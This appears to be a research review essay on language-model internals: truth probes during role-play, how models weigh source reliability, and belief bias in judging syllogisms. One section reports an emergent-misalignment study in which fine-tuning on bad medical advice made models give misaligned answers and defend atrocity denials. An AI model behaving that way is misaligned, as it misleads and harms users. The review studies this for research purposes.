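Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, asked whether a model that plays Charles Darwin comes to represent Darwin's mistakes as true. They used ten historical figures, including Darwin, Ada Lovelace and Thucydides, and five generic types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each, they generated 120 false statements that the person would probably have believed, such as that a "luminiferous aether" transmits light, and 120 false statements on similar topics that the person would have rejected. Since both sets are false, any difference in how the model represents them can't come from their truth.

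Their main model was Llama 3.3 70B. They trained the probe on plain true and false statements from Marks and Tegmark's collection and put its scores on a common scale:

calibrated score = (score − average for false statements) / (average for true statements − average for false statements)

A typical false statement scores 0 on this scale and a typical true one scores 1.

The simplest way to create a character was a prompt describing the person's era, style and knowledge. Persona fine-tuning trained the model on 300 answers written in character. Character training first trained the model to prefer answers that fit a short description of the person's voice and worldview, then trained it on self-descriptions written as that person.

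For comparison, Sturgeon and colleagues included models with emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow harmful material makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. These models were fine-tuned on bad medical advice, after which 6 percent of Llama's answers to open-ended questions counted as misaligned.

They also tested how firmly the models held to false claims. They started each conversation with the model asserting a false claim, then either challenged the claim ("Are you sure? Many experts disagree.") or asked a follow-up question whose answer depended on it.

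| Training | Shift towards "true" | Defended the claim when challenged | Reasoned from the claim later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The rows are not strictly comparable. The 0.12 is the rise for the character's beliefs minus the rise for falsehoods the character would have rejected. The 0.28 comes from statements that deny atrocities or praise the people responsible for them, and does not involve historical characters. The 56 and 82 percent figures cover 13 kinds of falsehood, including ordinary factual errors.

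The clearest result is for persona fine-tuning. The model identified itself as the character, such as Darwin, 98 percent of the time, but the character's false beliefs scored only 0.43 on the scale after training. They must have started near 0.38, perhaps because discarded theories sound more plausible than random errors, so training changed their score little. Statements that were true both in the character's time and now scored 0.86. When challenged, the model usually retracted the false claim, often while staying in character, but it defended true claims from the same period 65 percent of the time.

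Prompting the model to play the character did lower the truth probe's raw scores for every kind of statement, including plain truths, but it lowered them least for the character's own beliefs. Sturgeon and colleagues checked whether the probe was just detecting what the character would endorse by training a second probe to tell the character's false beliefs from other falsehoods. The second probe was 95 percent accurate, and its direction was almost exactly at right angles to the truth direction, which suggests that the model represents truth separately from what the character believes.

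But that second probe may just be detecting old theories, without any reference to Darwin, because one set of statements consists of real theories that people once held and the other largely of invented ones. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) provides better evidence that models can represent two points of view at once. It used short stories whose main character may be mistaken, and separate probes could detect what the character believed and what was true in the story.

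Character training is harder to interpret. It made the model deny modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original did, so the character clearly affected more than the model's manner of speaking. But the size of the shift in the truth signal depends on how the researchers measured it. At a deeper layer, the signal for the character's beliefs rose by 0.20 relative to the other falsehoods with a probe retrained on the altered model. The rise was 0.04 with the original probe and scale, and 0.39 with the original direction on a new scale. All three measurements show an increase, but they differ too much to establish how large the shift was.

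The shift under emergent misalignment doesn't have this problem, since it was even larger with the original probe. It was about 0.29 for statements denying atrocities, 0.27 for those praising the perpetrators and only 0.01 for everyday factual errors. But the model defended falsehoods of all 13 kinds, including those whose scores had barely moved, so its defence of a claim is not evidence that it represented the claim as true. Some of the statements, such as one calling Stalin "a great leader", are partly value judgments, and a higher score for these may reflect approval.

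Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that role-play selects a character the model already contains, while emergent misalignment partly reshapes the model's worldview. On the persona account of training, the bad medical advice may instead have changed the Assistant, the model's default character. A truth signal that always followed the current character would then shift too.

### Being told something and being someone

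In both studies, general facts kept their positions along the truth direction, during the long conversations in one and the historical role-play in the other. The results seem to conflict on claims about which the character has an opinion. Gemma's signal reversed for claims about chakras, while Llama's barely changed for claims about the aether.

One difference is that the chakras transcript is full of assertions about chakras, whereas the Darwin prompt describes his style and the limits of his knowledge but doesn't tell the model that the aether exists. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) showed, with models from the Llama 2 and OLMo families, that assertions can move a truth signal even when the model isn't given a role.

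In one of their examples, the question is whether New York has its shortest period of daylight in December or June. Before the answer come premises, such as that New York is in the northern hemisphere, and the text labels each premise correct or incorrect. For the smaller Llama 2 model, one probe that had trained without premises gave these average probabilities:

| What came before the answer | Answer that the premises support | Answer that the premises contradict |
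|---|---|---|
| No premises | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Premises labelled correct | 0.78 | 0.24 |
| Premises labelled incorrect | 0.59 | 0.41 |

The premises are true, so a model that relied on its own knowledge would ignore the labels, and the last two rows would be the same. If the model instead accepted what the text asserted, premises labelled incorrect would not support an answer, and the 0.59 would be 0.50 or less. The figures fall between these two cases, closer to the second. Schouten and colleagues also compared two versions of OLMo, one fine-tuned to follow instructions and one not. In the later layers, the fine-tuned version came closer to accepting what the text asserted.

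Irrelevant text also easily disturbed the same probe. An unrelated premise shifted the probability of an answer about nine-tenths as much as a relevant one, and a string of random characters shifted it slightly more than a relevant premise. Training the probe on texts that included premises roughly halved these errors. So when a model appears to accept a conversation's claims, the cause may sometimes be that the probe gives wrong readings on any text longer than its training examples. This can't fully explain the Gemma results, because Gemma's readings on general questions held up in the same conversations.

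Schouten and colleagues then shifted the larger Llama 2 model's activations for the premises towards "false", which lowered the probability of the answers those premises support by up to ten percentage points. The truth signal for one sentence therefore helps determine the signal for the next. This effect could build up over a long conversation, with each assertion that the model represents as true raising the truth signal for the next.

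*How Context Shapes Truth* approaches the effect of context through geometry. For each statement, its researchers computed a truth direction with and without an accompanying passage and measured the angle between the two. If a direction turns by an angle θ, a probe fixed to the old direction picks up only a fraction of the original separation:

separation the old probe picks up = cos θ × full separation

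When the truth direction turns by 60 degrees, the old probe picks up half the signal. At 90 degrees it picks up none, and beyond that it ranks false statements above true ones. In four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, the old and new directions were nearly at right angles in the early layers and closest together around the middle layers. Passages that contradicted what the model had stored turned the direction further than passages that agreed with it. In the final layer of Llama 3.1 8B, contradictory passages turned it 13 to 22 degrees more than various kinds of random text did.

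These angles may, however, reflect changes in how the model prepares to agree or disagree, rather than in how it represents truth. The direction for each statement is the difference between the model's activations when it is prompted to support the statement and when it is prompted to refute it. The label "true" or "false" only determines the order of subtraction. If every label were wrong, both directions would reverse and the angle between them would stay the same.

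### The statement or the coming answer

In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) used one-sentence prompts that told the model to respond as an American liberal Democrat or as an American conservative Republican, so assertions in the prompt can't explain their results. They trained truth probes on uncontroversial statements based on Wikipedia, without giving the model a role, and then applied the probes unchanged to 360 statements on disputed topics such as climate change and election integrity.

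On ordinary facts, the probes for Llama 3.1 8B were 94 to 99 percent accurate without a role and stayed accurate when the model played one, except for one probe that fell from 97 to 88 percent in the conservative role. On the disputed statements, the readings depended on the political role. For claims that liberals tend to endorse, the logistic regression probe's median probability of truth was 86 percent with no role, 98 percent in the liberal role, and well below 50 percent in the conservative role. Probes for whether an action is morally acceptable showed a similar pattern.

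A one-sentence prompt thus had an effect on political claims that 300 examples of Darwin's answers did not have on claims about the aether. The subject may be part of the reason. Models are trained on present-day text in which both sides argue confidently about climate policy and elections, while text about the aether mostly treats it as a discarded theory.

Kozlowski and colleagues favour a broader explanation, that a role rearranges the relations between many concepts at once. In the liberal role, words closer to "liberal" also tended to be closer to "good" (a correlation of 0.75). In the conservative role, the same was true of words closer to "conservative" (0.79), and without a role there was almost no relation. These rearrangements affected behaviour, since they helped predict how steering the model along one concept would change its ratings on another. The truth direction itself probably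 stayed roughly in place, because it still sorted ordinary facts, while the disputed claims seem to have moved from one side of it to the other.

The studies also differ in where they read the activation. Sturgeon and colleagues read it at the end of the statement, Kozlowski and colleagues at the end of the prompt, just before the model responds, and Lampinen and colleagues at the answer itself. When Marks and Tegmark swapped activations between prompts, they found separate sites at the end of the statement and where the model produces its answer. A probe at the end of a statement may reflect more about the statement, while one just before or at the answer may reflect more about what the current character will say. The political results fit this. Even in the conservative role, Llama rarely denied climate change, and the probes classified many conservative claims as untrue.

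If this is right, the studies measure different things and need not conflict. The readings at or near the answer would then be open to Yu and colleagues' objection that probes for correctness follow whichever answer the model prefers. Training on opposite day ruled out only one way for the preferred answer to differ from the true one, and not the way they differ after a chatbot has claimed for several pages to be a god.

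However, Sturgeon and colleagues also scored statements placed in the model's own turn, as if it had said them, and found much the same as before. Putting a statement in the model's voice is therefore not enough to change the signal, which may depend instead on whether the model has a question to answer. A direct test would give the same model the same claims, once as bare statements and once as questions, and take readings at both positions. Half of the runs would include only a description of the character, and the other half would include a long conversation in which the character asserts the claims.

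### What would count as the model's own verdict

Removing the role doesn't solve the problem, because on the persona account the Assistant is a role too. A more workable definition of "the model's own verdict" is the verdict that stays the same across roles and that the model relies on once it stops playing them. For example, an actor who plays a flat-earther still expects a long flight to follow a curved route.

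The basic test crosses the truth of a claim with the character's opinion of it:

| Claim | Character | Signal that follows the facts | Signal that follows the character |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | accepts it | high | high |
| True | rejects it | high | low |
| False | accepts it | low | high |
| False | rejects it | low | low |

Only the middle rows distinguish the two signals. Ying and colleagues used a similar design when they instructed a model to pretend to be dishonest, and the probe they had trained on ordinary facts followed neither pattern. A fair test would have to use characters and topics that were not in the probe's training data, and include claims that the model has to work out, such as which of two products is larger.

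Even if a signal followed the facts in all four rows, that would show only that the model encodes this information, not that it uses it. To test for use, researchers could have the character assert a false claim, steer the truth signal while the character is speaking, and then ask the model to drop the role and say whether the claim is true. If the signal reflects the model's own judgment, steering it should change this final answer but leave most of the character's lines unchanged. Steering a signal for what the character endorses should instead change the character's lines and leave the final answer mostly unchanged.

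*ANIMASK* (2026) describes a behavioural version of the comparison. It replays a simulated story, removes the character's description at each decision, and compares what the character did with what the model does without that description. The same method could be used to compare truth signals, but the earlier conversation would have to stay in the prompt. Otherwise the test would remove the assertions along with the role.

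Such a test would be demanding. In the debate about consciousness, a signal of the model's own view would have to stay steady while the model argued both sides. The direction that Lampinen and colleagues fitted did not stay steady, but they had trained it on only one kind of role-play, and a probe trained on several debates might do better on a new one. At the end of the chakras conversation, the probe did not rank the right answers above the wrong ones, even after the chatbot had stepped out of character and criticized its own claims. This result is harder to reconcile with the idea that the model holds its own verdict while playing a role.

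## Whether models weigh the reliability of sources

A model that has not itself judged whether a claim is true may still have a good reason to accept it if the person making it is usually right. In 2010 the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber and colleagues named people's ability to evaluate what others tell them "epistemic vigilance". Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, describe its two parts as attention to who is speaking and attention to whether what they say is internally consistent. If a respected cardiologist reports that a drug helped 12 out of 10 patients, the cardiologist's reputation is a reason to believe the report, but the numbers are impossible. According to *Under the Influence* (2026), children learn remarkably early to track how accurate an informant has been.

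A language model could learn to judge how reliable a source is, but it could also learn a shortcut. In ordinary text, institutional names and careful descriptions of method often accompany accurate claims, so a model could predict text well by responding to these signs without checking the claims. To tell which of these a model has learned, an experiment has to separate the signs of authority from what normally justifies them. In these experiments, a model "trusts" a source if that source has more influence on what the model learns or answers.

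### Trust acquired in training

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model learns more readily from a source that has been reliable before. They used Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, and gave thousands of famous people random aliases. A definition such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra" linked the alias "xyz" to Cleopatra, and the tag "qwerty" stood for the source. The tags were also random strings, so they initially meant nothing to the model.

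In the first stage, the model trained on definitions and on separate questions and answers about the aliases, such as "What did xyz do? Queen". Definitions with one tag always agreed with these answers, while definitions with the other tag never did. For example, a definition with the second tag might identify "abc" as Socrates when the answers described someone who had lived in Britain. In the second stage, the model trained only on definitions of new aliases, some with one tag and some with the other. It then answered questions about the new aliases more accurately if their definitions had carried the tag that was reliable in the first stage.

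Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe the effect as small but significant. It was larger when they asked directly for the name behind an alias, and it grew with model size. On that direct question, however, the model did even better with a third tag it had never seen, a result they can't explain. The clearer finding is therefore that the model learned less from the source that had been wrong.

The experiments also varied how reliable the good tag was. When it was right 95 percent of the time, the model relied more on the tag than on whether a definition fitted the answers it had trained on, even though it had learned to rely on the tag because tagged definitions usually fitted those answers.

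Their main explanation concerns gradients. A gradient is the change to the model's parameters that a training example calls for. If a definition has the gradient g₁ and a question about the same alias has the gradient g₂, their alignment is

alignment = (g₁ · g₂) / (length of g₁ × length of g₂)

Alignment is 1 when both examples push the parameters in the same direction, so that learning the definition also improves the answer, and 0 when learning one does not help with the other. After the first stage, before the model had seen any of the new definitions, alignment was already higher for those with the reliable tag. Training in small batches tends to favour parameters for which different examples push in the same direction, and in the first stage such agreement did less harm with the reliable tag. The effect weakened as the batches grew, but the model's general performance also fell, so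 this result only partly supports the explanation.

This kind of trust depends on a source's track record, which is a good reason to believe a source. But the model doesn't seem to use that record when it answers. When definitions were in the standard word order, a probe on the activations for a question failed to identify which tag the definition had carried. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found the same effect in a small image classifier, with a pattern of pixels as the tag. The effect looks more like a habit in how models learn than an assessment of the source.

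### Invented sources and repeated claims

When a prompt names its sources, there is a way to calculate how much weight they deserve. Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, which are equally likely beforehand. One source says A and is right with probability r₁. Another says B and is right with probability r₂. If their errors are independent, then

odds of A over B = [r₁ / (1 − r₁)] ÷ [r₂ / (1 − r₂)]

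If a source that is right 90 percent of the time says A and one that is right 60 percent of the time says B, the odds in favor of A are 9 ÷ 1.5 = 6, which is a probability of 86 percent. Each additional independent source of the weaker kind that says B divides the odds by 1.5, so five more make B more likely. If the same weak source repeats itself, the odds stay at 6.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 open models on conflicts of this kind. They wrote 7,440 pairs of tables about fictional people, buildings and events. The tables in a pair differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and both versions were equally plausible. The sources were fictional as well: civil registries and other agencies, local newspapers, private individuals, and social media users with names like @GrantedMortal7505. For each pair, the researchers measured

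source preference = probability of an answer with the sources named − probability of the same answer without them

If naming the sources raises an answer from 50 to 60 percent, the preference is 10 percentage points. Every pair was run in both orders, so a model that always favoured the first table would show no preference.

All 13 models preferred information with a named source to information without one. Taken together, they ranked government first, then newspapers, with individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 preferred both government and newspapers to both individuals and social media users. The models also leaned towards newspapers with a larger circulation and users with more followers.

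This ranking can't show that the models assessed anyone's reasons, because the tables didn't give any. It could still be a sensible use of the only information available, since a civil registry usually does know when people were born. A further test makes that reading harder to accept. Schuster and colleagues set one government table against a claim from social media and presented the claim in three ways:

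- Two different users each had their own copy of the table. Preferences moved by an average of 34 points, and every model now favoured social media.
- The same two users shared a single table, with both names at the top. Preferences moved by only 6 points, and the models stayed with the government.
- One user's table appeared twice. Preferences moved by 30 points, again enough to favour social media in every model.

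The models responded to a second copy of the same text but barely to a second person making the same claim, although only the second person should have counted. Telling them to assess the sources and disregard simple repetition helped, but in most cases it didn't fully restore the original ranking. Fine-tuning a small Gemma model to give the same answer with and without the repeated table worked better. Combined with a prompt to consider credibility, this cut the effect of repetition by up to 79 percent.

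### Track records that models recognize but don't use

The type of source is only a rough guide to its reliability. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) instead told models how often each source's earlier reports had proved correct. Two sources then disagreed about something, such as where an item was, and the researchers swapped the two records while leaving everything else unchanged:

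swap effect = share choosing B when B's source has the better record − share choosing B when A's source has it

The swap effect is 100 points for a model that always follows the source with the better record and 0 for a model that ignores the records. In a separate request, the researchers asked each model which source had the better record. They also measured how much the models' choices changed when reports came from independent observations rather than a shared one, and when only the order of the text changed.

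| Model | Picked out the better record | Swap effect | Effect of independence | Effect of text order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 | −8.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 | −13.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 | −2.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 18.3 | 5.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.7 | −0.2 |

All five models could identify which source had been more accurate, but they differed completely in whether they used this to choose between sources. When two sources are otherwise equal, even a slightly better record is reason enough to choose one, so a careful reasoner would get the same score as GPT-6 Sol. Its low score for independence may have the same cause, because if a model always chooses the source with the better record, other evidence can't change its choice. GPT-5.4 does nearly the reverse. It responds strongly to whether reports are independent,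 which the older models tested by Schuster and colleagues failed to do, but hardly at all to the sources' records.

These policies can change. Zhang and colleagues gave two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters a structured record of the evidence, then added a principle for weighing it. The principle raised the swap effect by 39 points in one model and 47 in the other. These models could evidently use a track record but didn't by default.

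### Impossible statistics from a credible analyst

Pradhan and Goley studied a source whose claim can be checked, so a model doesn't have to rely on the source's track record. In the experiment, a model reads a workplace chat in which four sources (an analyst, a senior colleague, an outside institution and a third party) disagree about a number, and then gives its own estimate. The chats concern customer retention at a company that investors are considering, the return on an advertising campaign, or the prevalence of a disease. The main comparison covered six models: three versions of Claude 4.5, Qwen 32B, OLMo 3.1 and GPT-5.4.

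In one case the analyst says that 75 percent of customers stay, while the others say 45, 48 and 45 percent. The analyst's influence is

influence = (model's estimate − average of the others) / (analyst's figure − average of the others)

The others average 46, so an estimate of 46 gives an influence of 0, an estimate of 75 gives 1, and 60.5, halfway between, gives 0.5.

The researchers wrote six versions of the analyst's message. The plainest gives only the figure. Another describes a sound method, with 18 months of data from 2,400 accounts, and reports a 95 percent confidence interval of 72 to 78 percent. A third has the same description but an interval of 74.97 to 75.03 percent, which is impossible with so few accounts. Even under ideal conditions the margin of error would be

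1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400) ≈ 0.017

or 1.7 percentage points either way. A margin of 0.03 points would take about eight million accounts. The remaining versions leave out the statistics or replace the sound method with technical language that doesn't suit the task.

When Pradhan and Goley showed models the message on its own and asked for a statistical review, the models identified the impossible interval in at least 95 percent of cases. The disease message had a subtler flaw. It reported a correlation of 0.97, although measurement error makes anything above about 0.75 implausible. Five models identified this flaw in 75 to 97 percent of cases, and GPT-5.4 did so in 20 percent. The advertising message reported a p-value lower than the experiment could produce, and no model identified that flaw in more than 23 percent of cases. The models also found fault with every sound message, so the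 results show that they could name a flaw when told to look for one, but not that they could recognize sound statistics.

In the chat, with the analyst disagreeing with everyone else, a sound method with valid statistics raised the analyst's influence by 0.45 on average compared with the bare figure. Part of that came from the statistics. Impossible statistics had about 74 percent of the extra pull of valid ones:

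(influence with impossible statistics − influence with none) / (influence with valid statistics − influence with none) ≈ 0.74

If the analyst's influence were 0.50 with the method alone and 0.60 with valid statistics added, it would be about 0.57 with impossible statistics added instead. Pradhan and Goley argue that impossible statistics shouldn't raise it at all, because they are no more credible than no statistics.

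The average hides a large difference between topics. The table below shows another of their measures, the analyst's share of the four sources' total influence, across all patterns of agreement. Equal weighting would give the analyst 25 percent.

| Topic and model | Sound method only | With valid statistics | With impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention, Claude Opus 4.5 | 60% | 72% | 60% |
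| Retention, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 66% | 44% |
| Retention, GPT-5.4 | 45% | 62% | 46% |
| Disease, Claude Opus 4.5 | 74% | 75% | 84% |
| Disease, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76% | 84% | 88% |
| Disease, GPT-5.4 | 61% | 69% | 76% |

On customer retention, where the flaw is easiest to see, these three models gave the impossible statistics almost no extra weight, as Pradhan and Goley think they should, while the other three gave them some. On disease, all six gave impossible statistics more weight than valid ones, perhaps because a correlation of 0.97 looks more impressive than one of 0.71. Opus and Sonnet had named that flaw in at least 96 percent of reviews, so the disease results are the best evidence that models can recognize a flaw but fail to take it into account. The advertising results are weaker evidence, because the models mostly missed the flaw even when they reviewed the message alone.

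The models' written reasoning shows that they can notice a flaw and still give it little weight. On retention, 12 to 29 percent of the reasoning texts questioned the statistics, but about half to three-quarters of those still endorsed the analyst. In one, Sonnet called an interval of 48.97 to 49.03 percent suspicious and wrote that "something seems off", but then gave the analyst's figure significant weight.

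Pradhan and Goley also trained probes on Qwen and OLMo. In the main test, they fitted each probe on one topic and tested it on another. In the chat, a probe for whether the method was sound or unsuitable reached an AUROC of 0.83 in Qwen and 0.92 in OLMo. A probe for whether the statistics were valid or impossible scored 0.87 and 0.88 on the message alone, but only 0.52 and 0.56 in the chat. They conclude that the models track the message's register, meaning its style of analytical language, while the signal for valid numbers nearly disappears.

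Pradhan and Goley's averages of 0.87 and 0.88 count any score below 0.5 as its mirror image, so a probe that got every message backwards scored 1.0. The probe trained on disease, for example, ranked the retention messages in exactly the wrong order. Without the reversal, the averages are about 0.40 and 0.46. So even for messages shown in isolation, the models don't seem to have a single direction for valid statistics that works across topics. The probes may have detected something simpler, such as very small numbers, which distinguish the impossible statistics in two of the topics but not in the third. The chat removes whatever the topics have in common, but it leaves some trace of the flaw, since a probe trained and tested on retention alone still scored 0.995 in OLMo.

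The evidence about the method is stronger. The probe for it still worked after controlling for message length and the amount of jargon. To test whether Qwen uses the analyst's description, the researchers scrambled the description's tokens and then restored the original activations one layer at a time. Restoring them in the early layers recovered much of the original estimate when none of the others agreed with the analyst, but very little when most of them did. The results were almost the same for valid and impossible statistics.

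It is unclear how far the models were responding to the look of authority. Technical vocabulary wasn't enough, since unsuitable jargon gave the analyst hardly more influence than the figure alone. The messages describing a sound method also contained more useful information, such as the period the data covered, so some of their extra weight may reflect a fair judgment of the method. Stressing the colleague's seniority had no measurable effect. Disclosing a conflict of interest changed the analyst's influence by only 0.02, although a careful listener should take such a conflict into account. But the disclosures were easy to miss. In one, the analyst only mentions having built the model while bringing the company in as a possible investment.

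Pradhan and Goley then tried prompting the models to check. A general instruction to evaluate all the sources critically had little effect. The most specific prompt, a checklist of the kinds of flaw to look for, made some models distrust valid statistics as well as impossible ones, and Pradhan and Goley conclude that prompting produces blanket scepticism without discernment. Their figures, however, show some discernment with the checklist. With no extra prompt, Opus gave the analyst an influence of 0.68 with valid statistics and 0.67 with impossible ones. With the checklist, these fell to 0.50 and 0.28. The gap between valid and impossible statistics widened in all six models, though in Qwen and OLMo trust in both kinds rose. The checklist helped only because whoever wrote it already knew which flaws to list.

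### The name on the masthead

Models can learn the reputations of real publishers from their training data. Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, showed screenshots of news articles to models that can process images, changing only the name of the outlet, and asked whether the outlet was a credible, trustworthy news source. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the probability of "yes" relative to "no" ranged from about 1 percent for the *National Enquirer* to over 99 percent for *The New York Times*. The model's ranking of eight outlets had a correlation of 0.88 with ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check.

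In a second test, the researchers wrote two versions of each article with the same facts. One attributed the facts to named people and public records, and the other used anonymous sources and sensational language. The outlet's name affected the model's answer about 1.8 times as much as the quality of the sourcing. On average, the probability of a "yes" was about 83 percent for a poorly sourced article from a reputable outlet and 27 percent for a well-sourced article from a disreputable one. When the researchers instead asked whether the article cited specific sources, the model's answer depended on the text and not on the outlet.

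Liao and Cao describe this as deference to the source over the evidence. Their question may partly explain it, because it asks about the news source rather than the article, and a person asked the same thing would also consider the outlet. The model wasn't responding to just any sign of authority, since a named author, an authority quoted in the text and a more serious page layout all affected it much less than the sourcing did. Telling the model to judge by the evidence and ignore the outlet reduced the override by 89 percent, a much better result than Pradhan and Goley got from their prompts. This may be because anyone can see whether an article names its sources, but recognizing an impossible correlation requires knowing what is possible.

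In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) found a similar gap between identifying the better source and acting on that judgment. When only a piece of fan fiction answered a factual question, OpenAI's o3 repeated the story's answer 99.8 percent of the time, despite an instruction to ignore untrustworthy sources. When an encyclopedia entry contradicted the story, o3 was wrong only 2.8 percent of the time.

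There is less evidence on whether models register how trustworthy an ordinary writer is. In *Do You Trust Me?*, Yeo, Churina and Jaidka (2026) trained probes on people's accounts of their purchases. The best probe for each of three small models was 62 to 67 percent accurate. The labels recorded whether readers found the writer trustworthy, so even perfect accuracy would have shown only that the models register how trustworthy a writer seems.

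### When deference is reasonable

People can't check most of what they read, and a source's reputation is often the best evidence they have. It is reasonable to accept a registry's date of birth over a stranger's, because registries seldom get such dates wrong. Liao and Cao call the models' trust in news brands mostly warranted, and Schuster and colleagues consider trust in institutions generally good. Even Habermas, who holds that nobody can understand reasons without judging them, could accept deference based on a judgment of the source.

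Deference of this kind should depend on what the source is in a position to know. Schuster and colleagues mention a 1951 study in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible about atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, although *Pravda* was an institution and Oppenheimer an individual. They also point out that outside interests can capture institutions, and that marginalized people are sometimes more credible than the official view. A fixed ranking that puts government above newspapers and newspapers above individuals would get such cases wrong. A model that follows track records, as GPT-6 Sol did, could judge them correctly if it knew each source's record on the subject.

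The defence doesn't cover a preference for whatever appears twice, since copying a table doesn't make its source more reliable. It does cover part of what Pradhan and Goley found. An impossible interval may be a typing error, and an analyst with data from 2,400 accounts may still know more than a colleague with a hunch, so a model can detect the flaw and still reasonably stay close to the analyst's figure. But there is no good reason to give the analyst more weight for an impossible correlation than for a valid one, as all six models did in the disease chats.

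## Whether models distinguish good arguments from believable conclusions

People tend to accept a bad argument when they already believe its conclusion, and to reject a good one when they don't. Language models often do the same. Arguments test the three views differently from single statements, because whether a conclusion follows depends on how several statements relate to each other, and stored facts can't settle that. A truth signal may be only a match with stored facts, and even the logical truths on which Ying and colleagues tested their probes are single statements. Habermas's case was also most convincing about arguments, when he said that understanding reasons involves judging how well they support a claim.

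### How much a believable conclusion matters

Bertolazzi and colleagues gave their syllogisms to ten open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They built the arguments from ten sets of nested terms, such as labradors, dogs and canines, and asked each model to answer "valid" or "invalid" according to whether the conclusion follows. Here are the accuracies for Qwen2.5-32B, first when it answered directly and then when it wrote out its reasoning before answering:

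| Argument | Conclusion | Direct answer | After written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | true | 100.0% | 98.7% |
| Valid | false | 60.9% | 93.1% |
| Invalid | true | 67.5% | 86.7% |
| Invalid | false | 98.0% | 100.0% |

The content effect measures how much the truth of the conclusion sways the verdict:

Δ valid = accuracy with true conclusions − accuracy with false conclusions

Δ invalid = accuracy with false conclusions − accuracy with true conclusions

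content effect = (Δ valid + Δ invalid) / 2

The content effect would be 1 if the model judged only by the conclusion and 0 if the conclusion made no difference. When the model answers directly, the two differences are 39.1 and 30.5 percentage points, which gives a content effect of 0.348. When it writes out its reasoning, the differences shrink to 5.6 and 13.3 points, and the content effect falls to about 0.095.

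The content effect is the average increase in "valid" answers when the conclusion is true rather than false. Logical form had a larger influence than this. When answering directly, Qwen called about 80 percent of the valid arguments valid and about 17 percent of the invalid ones, a gap of 63 percentage points. With written reasoning, the gap widened to 89 points. Qwen was therefore already judging logical form when it answered directly, but the truth of the conclusion biased its answers.

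Across the ten models, the content effect ranged from 0.06 to 0.42 when they answered directly and from −0.01 to 0.15 when they wrote out their reasoning. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025) tested 14 models and found a belief bias in 12. The bias was below 2 points in the strongest models and reached 47 points in the weakest.

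The large figures are hard to trust. Poddar and colleagues measured the bias as accuracy on arguments where logic and belief agree minus accuracy on arguments where they conflict. They included arguments in made-up words, such as "some zimons are not glorps", and counted their conclusions as unbelievable. Their totals imply that 64 of the 82 arguments in the first group are invalid, but only 20 of the 78 in the second. A model that called every argument incorrect would score 78 percent on the first group and 26 percent on the second, so it would appear to have a bias of 52 points even though the conclusions had no effect on its answers. The formula that Bertolazzi and colleagues used avoids this problem because it compares valid arguments only with valid ones, and invalid only with invalid. The low figures for the strongest models are more reliable, since a model that nearly always answers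 correctly can't have much belief bias or much of a tendency to call arguments incorrect.

Training can remove most of the content effect. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on arguments in which abstract placeholders replaced real things. The model then judged 96 percent of the arguments in a competition correctly and showed little content effect.

### Two directions that overlap

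To find out why the conclusion interferes, Bertolazzi and colleagues compared how models judge arguments valid or invalid with how they judge single statements true or false. For each task, they took the activations at the last token before the answer, grouped them by the model's own verdict instead of the correct answer, and computed the difference between the two groups' means. This gave a validity direction, from "invalid" to "valid", and a truth direction, from "false" to "true".

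Steering reversed nearly every verdict in each task when it used that task's direction in the late layers. In the layers where steering worked well, the two directions were roughly 50 to 60 degrees apart in the two main models (cosine similarity 0.48 to 0.64).

Adding the truth direction while a model judged an argument could also turn "invalid" into "valid", and adding the validity direction could turn "false" into "true". In nine of the ten models, this reversed more than three-quarters of the verdicts in at least one layer. Bertolazzi and colleagues conclude that models conflate validity with plausibility, their term for the truth of the conclusion.

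But "valid" and "true" have something else in common, which is that both express approval. Suppose each direction is the sum of a shared part of length a, which stands for approval, and a part of length b that is specific to its task. If all these parts are at right angles to one another, then

cosine similarity = a² / (a² + b²)

When a and b are equal, the similarity is 0.5. A model could therefore represent logical form and factual truth entirely separately and still produce the observed overlap if approval made up half of each direction in this sense. Approval would also explain the steering results, because pushing the model towards a favourable verdict would work in either task. This explanation is plausible because the researchers took their measurements just before the answer and in late layers, where the coming verdict is likely to dominate.

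Two control tasks show that the overlap doesn't arise just from having two possible answers or a shared vocabulary. In one, the models judged whether requests were harmful or harmless. In the other, they judged whether one term was broader or narrower than another, using the same ten sets of terms as the syllogisms. One control direction had a similarity of 0.10 to 0.13 with the validity direction, and the other −0.12 to −0.17. But calling a request harmless, or a term broader, doesn't endorse a claim, so these controls can't rule out a shared component for approval. A better control would be to ask "Is this argument invalid?" half of the time, so that "yes" would be the correct answer for bad arguments as often as for good ones.

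Using the models' own verdicts creates another problem, because Qwen called more arguments valid when their conclusions were true. If the four kinds of argument in the table were equally common, 68 percent of the arguments it called valid would have true conclusions, compared with 33 percent of those it called invalid. The difference between the group averages would then partly reflect truth. With written reasoning, these shares are 55 and 45 percent, so the directions should overlap much less if this imbalance were the main cause of their similarity. Across all the models, however, the similarity did not differ significantly between the two ways of answering.

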